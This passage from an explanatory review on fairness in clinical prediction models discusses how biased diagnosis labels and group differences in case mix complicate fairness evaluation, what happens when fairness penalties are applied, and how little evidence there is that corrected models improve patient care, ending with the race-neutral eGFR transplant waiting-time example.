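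Using recorded diagnoses as the outcome can also make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients with psychosis have schizophrenia, but doctors diagnose it in 15% of the Black patients. A model that correctly predicts 10% for everyone will have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5 for Black patients and will seem to underestimate their risk, while a model that reproduces the overdiagnosis will have a ratio of 1. Similarly, AUROC may fall after a correction because the model has stopped predicting doctors' errors.

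Setting the direct effect of gender to zero is not always right, either. Men make up only 4% to 22% of people diagnosed with lupus. Some of this gap may come from missed diagnoses in men, but the data cannot show how much. If women really do get lupus more often, a model with no effect of gender will underestimate their risk.

### Why a fair model can look unfair

A common fairness check, *disaggregated evaluation*, calculates a model's accuracy separately for each group and treats a gap as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that such gaps can arise even when a model makes the best possible predictions from representative data.

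For example, suppose that 10% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients have the outcome, whatever their group. A model predicts exactly these risks and flags the severe patients. There are 100 patients in each group, but group B has more severe cases:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 80 | 20 |
| Severe patients | 20 | 80 |
| Patients with the outcome | 16 | 34 |
| Share of these whom the model flags | 50% | 94% |
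| Patients without the outcome | 84 | 66 |
| Share of these whom the model flags | 14% | 73% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The model gives every patient the correct risk and treats equally ill patients alike, but it seems to miss half the cases in group A and to raise far too many false alarms in group B. To equalise these error rates, a developer would have to flag mildly ill patients in group A or ignore severely ill ones in group B.

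Pfohl and colleagues examined several causal graphs to find which kinds of equality between groups the best possible model guarantees. It did not guarantee equal overall performance under any of the graphs. If the model can use group membership, patients with the same predicted risk will have the same outcome rate in every group. Error rates were guaranteed to be equal under only one graph, where the disease is more common in one group but sick patients look alike in both groups, and so do healthy patients. This also requires the model to ignore group membership, which makes it miscalibrated in each group.

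They propose comparing each group with a reweighted version of the whole population:

Adjusted gap = average performance in the group − average performance in the population, weighted by P(group given v)

Here v is the variable that might explain the gap, which in the example is severity. Weighting the population to contain 20 mild patients for every 80 severe ones raises the share of cases flagged to 94%, the same as in group B, so the adjusted gap is zero. In US census data, recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted public insurance.

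A poor model can still have an adjusted gap of zero. For example, a model that predicted a 90% risk for mild patients and 5% for severe ones in both groups would have no gap after adjustment for severity. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using this comparison alongside ordinary accuracy measures, and choosing the adjustment variable v based on knowledge of how the data arose.

Adjustments of this kind cannot reveal a bias that the training and test data share. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues included half of the people with the outcome from one group but only a quarter from the other, and 80% of the people without the outcome from each group. If the true rate were 20% in both groups, the sampled rates would be 13.5% and 7.2%. A model could match both rates perfectly on held-out patients and still underestimate risk in both groups, more severely in the second. Finding the error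 requires outside information, such as blood tests from people whom doctors had not chosen to test.

### What happened when developers forced groups to match

Before causal methods became common in this field, developers often penalised differences between groups without asking what caused them. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested this approach on records from Stanford's hospitals, a US insurance database with more than 8 million patients, and MIMIC-III. It covered 25 combinations of database, outcome (including death, readmission and long hospital stays) and group characteristic (race and ethnicity, sex, or age).

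The penalties pushed neural networks to give each group the same distribution of predictions, either among all patients, among patients with the same outcome, or only among those who had the outcome. Strengthening the penalties that compared patients with the same outcome worsened performance within nearly every group. The models usually became less well calibrated too. One penalty increased the difference it was meant to reduce, between predictions for men and women who were later readmitted.

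Penalties that applied to all patients had more varied results. In the Stanford data, one raised the AUROC for predicting readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but the test set contained only about 45 readmitted Black patients, so chance could explain the improvement. The original model's AUROC for Black patients was well below the 0.78 for Asian patients. However, its average calibration error was less than one percentage point in both groups, so the lower AUROC did not mean that the model systematically overestimated or underestimated Black patients' risk.

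The newer results are more mixed. In the study by Kashyap and colleagues, resampling reduced the direct effect in all four diseases and raised the estimated AUROC in two of them. The penalty on error-rate gaps reduced the AUROC below 0.5 in three diseases, which resembles the 2020 finding but looks more like failed training than a loss of performance that fairness requires. An AUROC of 0.43 means that the model ranks patients worse than chance, so reversing its ranking would improve it. In lupus, the same penalty removed nearly all the effects while the AUROC fell only from 0.625 to 0.618.

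The 2020 study found worse performance within groups, but Kashyap and colleagues report the AUROC only for all patients together. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether causal methods avoid harming particular groups.

Results from other kinds of data are also mixed. UHN Research's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care* reports that adding fairness rules to models trained on clinical notes reduced bias in some models and accuracy in others. The researchers linked many of the differences between groups to how health care providers had written the notes, and a rule about predictions does not change the notes. Mesinovic and colleagues similarly point out that the discrimination that shaped the data may continue even when a model gives every group the same average prediction.

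### Do patients get better care?

A fairer prediction helps patients only if clinicians act on it and the resulting care works. Few studies have tested this. HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare* summarises a systematic review of how healthcare algorithms, and attempts to correct them, affect racial and ethnic disparities. Of the review's 63 studies, published between 2011 and September 2023, 51 were modelling studies, seven were prospective or compared periods before and after a change, and one was a randomised trial.

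In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) graded 16 studies of bias correction from 2018 to 2024. They rated 11 as preliminary and five as clinically validated, and found none that had tested a correction in actual clinical use. Some of the 16 studies have little to do with fairness between patient groups, such as one on detecting faulty radiotherapy plans.

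Studies of AI tools already in use do not show whether the corrections make predictions fairer. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that 18 of 23 studies considered equity in some way, but few formally evaluated whether the model was fair. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* warns against assuming that a tool works equally well for everyone just because nobody has reported a difference.

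No known study has followed patients to see whether a causally corrected prediction model improved their care or health. Some health systems have taken steps in that direction. UC Davis Health (2025) developed BE-FAIR, a model designed with equity in mind, to identify patients who may benefit from care management. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* describes a plan to put its model into clinical use and track disparities in the care that selected patients receive.

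A registered study listed by Syfrah tests whether a fairer model changes emergency doctors' judgement. The doctors estimate how likely patients are to need admission, first without a prediction and then with one from either the original or the updated model. The study's target is only ten participants, so it may show whether doctors follow the model, but it is far too small to show whether the model reduces disparities.

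A larger evaluation could follow the example of CHARTwatch, a hospital system that warns staff when a patient is at risk of death or transfer to intensive care. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes a comparison of patients before and after the system went into use. The researchers identified the earlier patients the model would have classed as high-risk, so that they could compare similar patients across the two periods. A hospital could do the same when it replaces an ordinary model with a corrected one, although other changes in care between the periods could affect the results.

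The closest evidence of a real benefit comes from the change in the equations for estimating kidney function, which removed race but did not use a causal graph. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the US with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below a threshold, and that the old equation could delay this start for Black patients. A later policy required transplant centres to recalculate the waiting time of Black candidates already on the list.

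*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined the results for 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. Of these, 109 were credited with extra waiting time, averaging 2.7 years with a median of 1.7. This improved their access to care, although the study does not show how many received a transplant sooner or lived longer. The improvement required a policy that compelled centres to act as well as a better equation. Another 104 patients could not benefit because they lacked the laboratory records needed to show when their kidney function had declined. If some of them lacked those records because doctors had tested them less, the policy was least able to compensate the patients most affected by unequal care.
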